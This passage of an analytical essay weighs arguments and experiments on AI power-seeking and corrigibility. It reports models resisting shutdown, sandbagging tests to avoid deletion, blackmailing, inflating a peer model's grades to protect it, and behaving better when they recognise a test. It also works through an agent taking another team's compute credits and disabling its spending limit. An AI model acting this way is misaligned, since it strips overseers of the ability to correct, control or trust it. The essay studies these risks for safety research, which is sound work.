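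The same account describes a companion study of simulated workplaces, where Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the model running the simulation tried to provoke them. The researchers attributed most of this to the models playing along with scenarios that looked fictional and pursuing tasks too eagerly. In one scenario, an agent had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing the agent. When the researchers deleted one sentence about wiping its weights (the numbers that make up the model), the sabotage rate fell from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent.

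Gemini's clean record in Google's own code is compatible with its poor record in *Instrumental Choices* because the two tests measure different things. Weakening a monitor wouldn't have helped a model finish its coding task, whereas taking credits from another team did solve the budget problem. The results fit a model that is too eager to complete its tasks and has no hidden agenda. However, DeepMind was testing its own models, and it reports that the over-eagerness seems to grow with capability.

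### Whose survival a model protects

The newest large study, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), finds much more resistance. It uses 142 scenarios in which a simulated person lets an agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand over its work to a replacement or report its own fault. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes. The rate was 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 4 per cent for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

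The figure is high partly because most scenarios combine several pressures, such as permanent deletion, no review of what the agent does and a poor chance that the work will succeed without the agent. The definition is also broad and includes protests and delays even when the agent eventually complies. In about 18 per cent of all episodes, the agent showed self-preservation and the step the person needed didn't happen. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. The study counts this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though many employers would prefer an agent that asked.

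Agents resisted most when they had to decide whether to give up access or computing power. All 15 models resisted at least sometimes, and the overall rate was 69 per cent. Bostrom's list would lead one to expect agents to hold on to resources. Because these agents were keeping what they already had, the result is little evidence of whether they would try to acquire more.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in who stands to lose. Agents gave wrong answers on purpose in a short knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. The narrow explanation doesn't fit this result well, because an agent doesn't fail a test on purpose in order to finish it.

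Other paired tests suggest motives besides self-interest. Agents that had to delete their own memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They broke the rules to save an ordinary software tool from a budget cut at least as often as to save themselves. Agents mentioned their own fate in 37 per cent of self-preservation cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, cases about their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of episodes, while those about the task stayed at 12 per cent.

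This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the threat of being wiped made no difference. But DeepMind had told its models that compliance came first, whereas the simulated person in *SurvAIval* left the choice open. A mild preference for survival could show up in *SurvAIval* but not in DeepMind's tests.

Some models also protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks, such as grading another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done honestly. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model without being asked to, for example by inflating its grades or interfering with its shutdown. Rates of protection reached 99 per cent for cooperative partners. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its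 own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had a partner and 1 per cent when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that its partner deserved an appeal.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but some of one model's rates differed from the original by more than 20 points. It also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job, and found no significant difference between how often models protected the employee and how often they protected another model, which makes loyalty among machines an unlikely explanation.

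Instrumental convergence doesn't explain these results well either, because saving a colleague doesn't help a model grade that colleague's work. The results better fit Amodei's account, in which models pick up humanlike motives from text. Even so, a model that lies to save a colleague's job is out of its user's control.

### How prompts and training change the rate

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a few words can change such behaviour. He gave versions of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-copying and avoiding monitoring. He ended the prompts either with an instruction to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first and keep control of the resources needed, or with an instruction to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter model trained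 to follow instructions proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69 per cent of answers with the first ending and 2.82 per cent with the second.

Before that training, the raw model still gave such answers in 25 per cent of cases with the restraining ending. Training a model to follow instructions therefore seems to make it easier both to restrain and to misuse, since anyone who can write the prompt can push it either way. The study scored one written answer per scenario, so it can't show what the models would do with real tools.

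Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same 76 scenarios to test one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at several points in its training. The later stages used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The rate of power-seeking rose from 25 per cent before reinforcement learning and preference training to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. If rewarding success makes a model more inclined to seek power, the rate should have risen throughout.

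That is fairly weak evidence against a simple link between reward and power-seeking. The two models that judged the answers agreed only 69 per cent of the time on average. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which could distort the comparison if training changed how long the model reasoned. Resources or survival would also do little to help a model that learns to solve maths problems in a single answer.

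### How to read a low rate

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. Suppose that such a model's true rate on similar tasks is 1 in 10,000. The chance of a clean record in 168 independent runs is

0.9999¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.98,

so researchers would almost certainly see nothing. If companies then gave the model a million such tasks a day, it would take about 100 shortcuts a day. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, a clean record in 168 runs rules out only rates above about 1.8 per cent, or 18,000 cases a day. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case at the rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 runs.

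These numbers don't transfer directly to real use. The 168 runs covered only 56 different situations, three times each, and the researchers had put a temptation in nearly all of them, while most real tasks offer none. A large number of cases also doesn't make a catastrophe. A hundred unauthorised transfers of cloud credits a day would be a serious nuisance, but they wouldn't disempower anybody. The argument about catastrophe depends on how often a model would take a step that people couldn't reverse, and none of these experiments measures that.

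Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 read invented emails showing that a manager was going to shut it down and was having an affair. Zhang and colleagues report that it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was an evaluation. This suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. But Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown because it took the notice to be a puzzle, so recognising a test can also make resistance more likely. In *SurvAIval*, two models described almost every episode as a test in their reasoning and still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of them.

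In only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts did Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues find clear signs that a model recognised it was being tested. That is encouraging, although a model can recognise a test without saying so. Their tasks were also short. An agent that works for weeks will find its route to a goal blocked more often than one that works for an afternoon, and shutdown would prevent more of its work, as with the coffee robot that had a hundred deliveries to make.

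*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of this and related behaviour and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. This rating isn't an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for applying its results outside the laboratory, and all covered models available by mid-2025.

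Results for newer models are mixed. In *SurvAIval*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had some of the lowest rates, but Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. Low rates in current models are therefore weak evidence about much more capable ones, especially if those models can succeed at things that current models don't attempt.

### What each side should have predicted

If models do whatever helps with their task, we would expect them to use a shortcut when it is useful and ignore it when it isn't, to take more shortcuts when the official route is blocked, and not to resist shutdown once the task is finished. All of this happened in tests. But if instructions were also too weak to hold back such reasoning, Gemini should have kept resisting after DeepMind's team clarified the priority, and it complied all 2,000 times.

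Critics who trust instructions and trained values to restrain models should have predicted low rates of resistance and rule-breaking where the rules were clear and a permitted route was open, and they were right. They had less reason to expect Grok 4 to resist shutdown 72 per cent of the time after being told to allow it, or models to take a forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when there was no other way to finish the task. Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved. Anyone who still held that view shouldn't have expected agents to fail a test on purpose to avoid deletion.

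None of these experiments could have refuted Thorstad's weaker claim, because none gave a model a chance to disempower humanity.

Low rates of shutdown resistance can't show whether critics or people who fear a treacherous turn are right, because both groups expect a model to behave well in any test it recognises. Open resistance at rates near 90 per cent fits neither view well, since a system that was hiding its aims would have let itself be switched off.

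## What a precise reply has to contain

Tests can settle a disagreement only if both sides have said beforehand what they expect. Popular versions of the power-seeking scenario, and of the replies to it, seldom include such predictions. A precise reply has five parts, and whoever proposes the scenario should provide five matching ones.

| Part | What the critic states | What the proposer states |
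|---|---|---|
| System and objective | Which system the reply covers, with what goal and what tools | The same, with grounds for thinking that people will build it |
| Premise | Which step of the argument is false | Whether power would merely help the system, or the system would pursue it, or would pursue it to the point of catastrophe |
| Mechanism | What makes the step false | What the system would do, and why that beats its alternatives |
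| Conditions | When the mechanism works and when it stops working | Which precautions the scenario assumes people have not taken |
| Observation | A result that would count against the reply | A result that would count against the scenario |

Some replies nearly meet this standard already. In the 2019 exchange, Zador objected that people might retaliate against a robot that attacked them. His objection concerns a robot with one coffee to deliver, and it denies that resisting would raise the robot's expected reward. The objection holds when the risk of retaliation exceeds the robot's gain from resisting. A robot that could disable its switch without anyone reacting would count against the objection.

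The proposer's duties are just as demanding. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim that a hostile mind is possible to the claim that one is likely. Thorstad finds similar gaps in the argument that AI would resist shutdown because staying on helps with a wide range of goals. An agent may have several goals, so the argument has to cover whole sets of goals and explain how the agent weighs them. If the conclusion is about catastrophe, the argument must also cover cases where the agent's actions would cause one and people have asked it to stop. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so it is harder to show that an agent would resist shutdown in those cases than in general.

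### Tracing an incentive on a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, with arrows that show what affects what. It contains the agent's decision, the things in the world that matter to the problem, and the agent's utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to check whether an agent could have a reason to control some variable X as a means to its goal. They prove that this is possible only if the arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to utility:

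decision → X → utility

Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system could gain by manipulating opinions. Suppose users click on 40 per cent of a neutral series of posts. They would click on only 30 per cent of a polarising series if it left their opinions unchanged, but it makes them angry, so they click on 50 per cent. A system that maximises clicks picks the polarising series.

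Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. The polarising series then scores 30 and the neutral one 40. The user's opinions may still change, but the change no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to cause it. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on, excluding the effect of earlier posts.

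The coffee robot's diagram has a path from the robot's decision, through the state of its off switch, to the delivery. Designers can break the path by putting the switch where the robot can't affect it, or by rewarding the robot for something that doesn't depend on the switch, such as the delivery that a separate model predicts if nobody touches the switch. But if the robot can influence that model, there is a new path through the model.

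Under the theorem, a critic who shows that there is no path has ruled out the incentive, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. A proposer who finds a path still has to show that the real probabilities and rewards create an incentive, because the path proves only that some would. For example, the coffee robot has a path in every row of its table, but it resists only when resisting would reduce its expected reward by less than the risk of shutdown would.

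The method requires people to know the causal links, and it can't compare the strength of two incentives. Its theorems cover only a single decision, although the choice of a whole policy can count as one. It also leaves out side effects. In Russell's cancer example, the patients suffer even though their suffering doesn't help the system find a cure and the system therefore has no incentive to control it.

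### When a robot would defer to a person

LeCun's critics asked why a robot would leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives one answer. The robot in the paper wants whatever the person wants, but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. If the person always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person.

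Suppose a robot wants to reorganise somebody's files. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 20 per cent chance that it does damage worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two options are worth

act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

let the owner decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot therefore waits. It treats the owner's decision as information, and being switched off tells it that the plan was a bad one.

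Now let the owner make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*,

so the robot defers only if the owner is wrong less than a third of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, and an error rate of just 2 per cent is enough to make it bypass the owner. A robot that is completely certain bypasses anyone who might ever wrongly stop a good plan. That is sometimes what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

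Deference can also fail when the robot has another source of information. If the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, read the owner's letters to find out for certain what they want, and then decide. If this reduces the payoff by 0.5, it is worth 7.5, so the robot disables the switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a related result by Garber and colleagues that having information that the person lacks can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

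Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. The off-switch game supports the conditional reply that a robot will accept shutdown if it aims to serve the person, its uncertainty matches its evidence, and the person is a better judge of the plan than the robot's other sources of information. Pessimists doubt the first condition, and the game doesn't show how to train a robot that meets it.

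### Agents that accept correction

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for an agent that lets its programmers change it or turn it off. Thorstad reports that they also required the agent not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to tend to repair broken safety measures, and to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. The difficulty is building a system that does all this and still works hard at its task.

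Rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it a reason to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose that a delivered coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and its designers add a reward *r* for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If *r* is 0.9, the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. If *r* is 1.1, the robot has a reason to press the button itself. It is indifferent only if *r* is exactly 1, and if the coffee machine then breaks, making delivery less likely, the same reward gives it a reason to press the button. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot has no reason to repair a broken switch, so it fails one of Soares and colleagues' conditions.

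Thornley proved a more general version in 2024. If an agent meets certain consistency conditions, cares only about the prospects that result from pressing or not pressing the button, and prefers one of those prospects to the other, it will reliably try to cause or prevent the pressing. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out requests. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't treat obeying and disobeying as equivalent. This is a good reply for agents that care about people's wishes, but Grok 4, which usually resisted shutdown after being told to allow it, shows that a request alone isn't always enough.

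Thornley's own solution is to design agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a complete sequence of the agent's actions and their consequences. Such an agent prefers more coffee to less in an eight-hour shift, but has no preference between a two-hour shift and an eight-hour one.

Suppose a robot delivers four coffees an hour and would need half an hour to disable its off switch. There is a 50% chance that somebody will switch it off after two hours. Otherwise, it runs for eight hours.

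| | Two-hour shift | Eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 8 coffees | 32 coffees |
| Spends half an hour on the switch | 6 coffees | 30 coffees |

An ordinary maximiser disables the switch, because that guarantees an eight-hour shift and 30 coffees, while leaving the switch alone gives it an expected 20. An agent of Thornley's kind compares the rows separately for each shift length, finds that tampering loses two coffees either way, and leaves the switch alone. The design depends on resistance having some drawback for the agent. If disabling the switch took no time, the two rows would be the same and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

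In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave roughly like this. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game longer. They learned to choose each game length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as the chosen length allowed.

Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning with that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The dodger ignores that paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores that its actions affect how long it will run. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

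The objection points to a real drawback, but the agent loses coins for the same reason that it is safe. Suppose instead that nobody will switch the robot off, but its battery has an even chance of running out after two hours unless the robot spends half an hour charging it. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the robot won't charge its battery either. The practical question is whether developers can train an agent to extend its running time only by permitted means, which requires the agent to distinguish permitted means from other means.

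Other designs try to avoid this drawback. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks safety values above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a given goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The method meets the shutdown-button conditions and also covers any new agents the system creates. Unlike the off-switch game, these proposals and Thornley's don't require the agent to be unsure of its objective. All of them still need a training method that reliably produces the agent they describe.

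### Replying premise by premise

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) comes closer to the standard than most critics. She divides the argument into three claims: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with bad goals would probably take control of the future. She lists gaps under each claim and, for nearly every one, describes what the world might look like if that gap matters.

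Under the first claim, she argues that a system can tend to bring about a result without searching every possible way to do it. A robot with a huge number of fixed responses could tidy a house reliably and never consider buying the house next door. If this difference matters, she expects AI systems that plan towards many different goals, such as making Walmart profitable, but rarely do anything shocking. She also points out that nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards goal-directed systems is, or how goal-directed a system must be to cause a disaster. If that matters, she expects demand to be mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, and few systems to act like maximisers. The agents that companies now sell for long tasks count against her expectation about demand, but they are much weaker evidence that many systems act like maximisers, since a system can work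 towards a goal without maximising anything.

Under the second claim, Grace questions whether slightly wrong values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, out of a machine's goals could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but systems trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. People leave things out when they write a list from memory, but a system trained on examples makes smaller errors. If she is right, we should observe that systems trained to care about what people care about "usually pretty much do, as far as we can tell". This test is weak because a system hiding different values would produce the same observation, an exception she mentions herself.

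She also rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, but few people expect them to end humanity. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever or consistent enough. Grace accepts that such answers may work, but says the original argument then has to rely on these differences explicitly. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

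### Switching it off, or never building it

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three arguments common in the media as numbered premises. Two of them don't deny any step of the case for power-seeking. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this and note that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. Even if a warning does distract people, it can still be true. The other argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious, so reducing those failings is enough. They reply that if every design mistake counts as a human failing, the argument is trivially true and gives no guidance. A critic could make it precise by naming a failing and showing that correcting it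 would stop the system in the scenario.

The remaining argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and make copies of itself beforehand, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that nobody would dare to switch it off. That answer depends on defining a superintelligence as a system far better than people in nearly every domain. A proposer who relies on this definition can answer any reply, so they should say which abilities the scenario needs and when a system might have them.

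"We can switch it off" becomes precise when the critic describes a particular system and how people would stop it. Suppose a model's weights would take six hours to copy out of a data centre through its outside connection, and operators can detect the transfer and cut the connection within ten minutes. Less than 3 per cent of the weights would get out. The critic can then claim that this model could not escape by copying itself, provided there is no other connection, the transfer looks unusual, and nobody inside helps. If a security team posing as the model got the weights out during a drill, that would count against the claim.

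The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the imagined doomsday computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues point out that this assumes people would recognise a dangerous system in advance and that everyone would cooperate to prevent it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading laboratories joined.

Grace supplies a mechanism that Pinker leaves out. If systems that pursue goals relentlessly cause trouble for their users, buyers will prefer less relentless ones, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. This works if the trouble appears early and affects the buyer. Grace admits that some of it will affect other people, so the market will probably produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society. The reply is weaker if a product keeps selling well after its misbehaviour becomes known. Companies already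 sell models that take forbidden shortcuts in tests, so buyers evidently tolerate some minor harm. We don't know how they would react to a system that had nearly caused a disaster.

### Wanting power and knowing better

The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume that an AI wishes to dominate (the coffee robot has no such wish), so the reply "Intelligence is not a wish to dominate" is true but doesn't answer it. A critic could instead deny a premise the argument does use, by saying that seeking power would be a poor way for the system to achieve its goals. Grace makes this case with her own wish for a good romance. Taking over the universe might help a little if it took no resources or effort, but it would take so much of both that it isn't worth considering. AI systems might need less of both, and she asks whether they would need so much less that the idea goes from laughable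 to obviously the best move.

Grace adds that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people. So, she argues, a single system somewhat cleverer than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. This applies only if few such systems exist or they don't work together, and she accepts that a large enough group could do it. If a small group of AI systems built important technology well ahead of everyone else, that would be evidence against her argument.

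Some critics expect an intelligent system to have good values because it is intelligent. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, has said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Müller and Cannon offer the most careful version of this reply in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, since escaping human control would take general intelligence like ours, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at finding means to a given end.

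Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. In the usual scenario, it realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To realise this, it has to think about things outside the game. But it is apparently unable to think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

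Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the system can consider all these ideas. Considering a claim is different from accepting it, and a more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more likely to win at Go", the system will correctly conclude that nothing is better than winning. If "better" means something else, such as less suffering, it can agree that killing everyone is worse and still not care. It would judge a proposed change of goal by its present goal, so it would usually refuse. Häggström's exception is a paperclip maximiser that adopts a new goal because a more powerful AI offers it a mountain of paperclips in return, and accepting produces more paperclips than refusing.

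Häggström concedes that his answer would fail if three contested views in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. If each view independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Even if all three were true, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive. Häggström also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal.

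Häggström's argument about what follows from intelligence is the stronger one. But he stipulates that his machine has a clear final goal, and training may not produce a goal that clear. Müller and Cannon's reply would be precise if it described how recognising a moral reason changes what a particular system does. Training that rewards a model for acting on its own moral judgements might be such a mechanism. Mythos 5 attacked despite answering, when asked, that the attack would do harm. This is evidence against the idea that recognising a moral reason is enough, at least in current models. Müller and Cannon say that they could well be wrong somewhere and that the risk is worth investigating.

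### What a bound has to limit

"Give it bounded goals" can mean a limit on time, on how much the system has to produce, or on what it may use. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. A short deadline therefore removes many reasons to seek power, but a robot with five minutes left can still gain by disabling its off switch. A limit on quantity doesn't limit effort. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making one paperclip takes over the world to check that it has made it. A limit on resources helps only if the system can't get round it or wouldn't try to.

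A reader of Grace's post argued that a much faster system could do in a short time what takes people years, so a short horizon would protect people less as systems improved. The critic should therefore define the deadline by how much the system could do before it. The critic also has to explain why training would produce a goal with the intended limit, since Grace herself says it is unclear whether training for short-term goals could produce long-term ones. An agent that kept a process running after its deadline, or saved resources for a later task that nobody had given it, would be evidence against the critic's reply.

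### A computing job that outruns its budget

Suppose an agent has to finish a climate simulation that needs another 10,000 processor-hours, but its account has only 8,000 left. It could use another team's account with a password from a shared folder, and it could switch off the spending limit that will stop the job. The proposer predicts that the agent will do both.

A vague reply might be: "It's only running a simulation. It doesn't want anything, and if it did something odd, somebody would turn it off." This leaves open whether the other team's hours would help the agent succeed, whether its objective gives it any reason not to take them, and who would notice if it did. Whoever noticed might also find that the spending limit had been the only way to stop the agent.

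A precise reply has to start with the incentive. Suppose the agent scores 1 for a finished simulation and 0 for an unfinished one, and has a 60 per cent chance of finishing undetected with the other team's hours. Using the password has an expected score of 0.6 and leaving it alone scores 0, so the proposer is right about an agent that maximises this score. If the agent can also score 0.7 by stopping and reporting the shortfall, reporting is better. But if the reward for reporting is too high, the agent will give up on jobs it could finish, like the robot that presses its own button. If an honest attempt has a 95 per cent chance of success when the account has enough hours, any reward between 0.6 and 0.95 will lead the agent to report when hours are short and attempt the job when they aren't.

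The developers can also break two paths in the influence diagram. Removing the password blocks the path through the other account, and moving the spending limit to a machine that the agent can't reach blocks the path through the limit. If that lowers the chance of finishing on somebody else's hours to 5 per cent, any reward for reporting between 0.05 and 0.95 will do, so a badly judged reward matters much less. The developers could then reply:

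> We deny that taking another team's hours would raise this agent's expected score. It gets 0.7 for reporting a shortfall, and we estimate that it would get 0.05 for trying to take the hours, because it has no password for another account and can't reach the spending limit. This holds as long as the agent acts on its score and has no route we've missed. We'll withdraw the claim if an audit finds such a route, or if the agent tries to take another team's hours in trial runs with the same rules.

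The proposer can now raise specific objections. The agent might lie to an administrator to get the hours transferred, a path the diagram omits. Training might have given it a stronger urge to finish jobs than the score implies, as seems to have happened with the models that took forbidden shortcuts when the official route was blocked. A thousand clean trial runs would rule out only rates of misbehaviour above about 0.3 per cent, and the agent might have recognised them as trials. The developers also haven't addressed a more capable successor, which could find routes that neither they nor their auditors had thought of.

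A proposer who offers the story as a step towards catastrophe still has at least as much to explain. The agent needs 2,000 more processor-hours to finish a simulation, but the scenario doesn't yet include any reason for it to want more after that.
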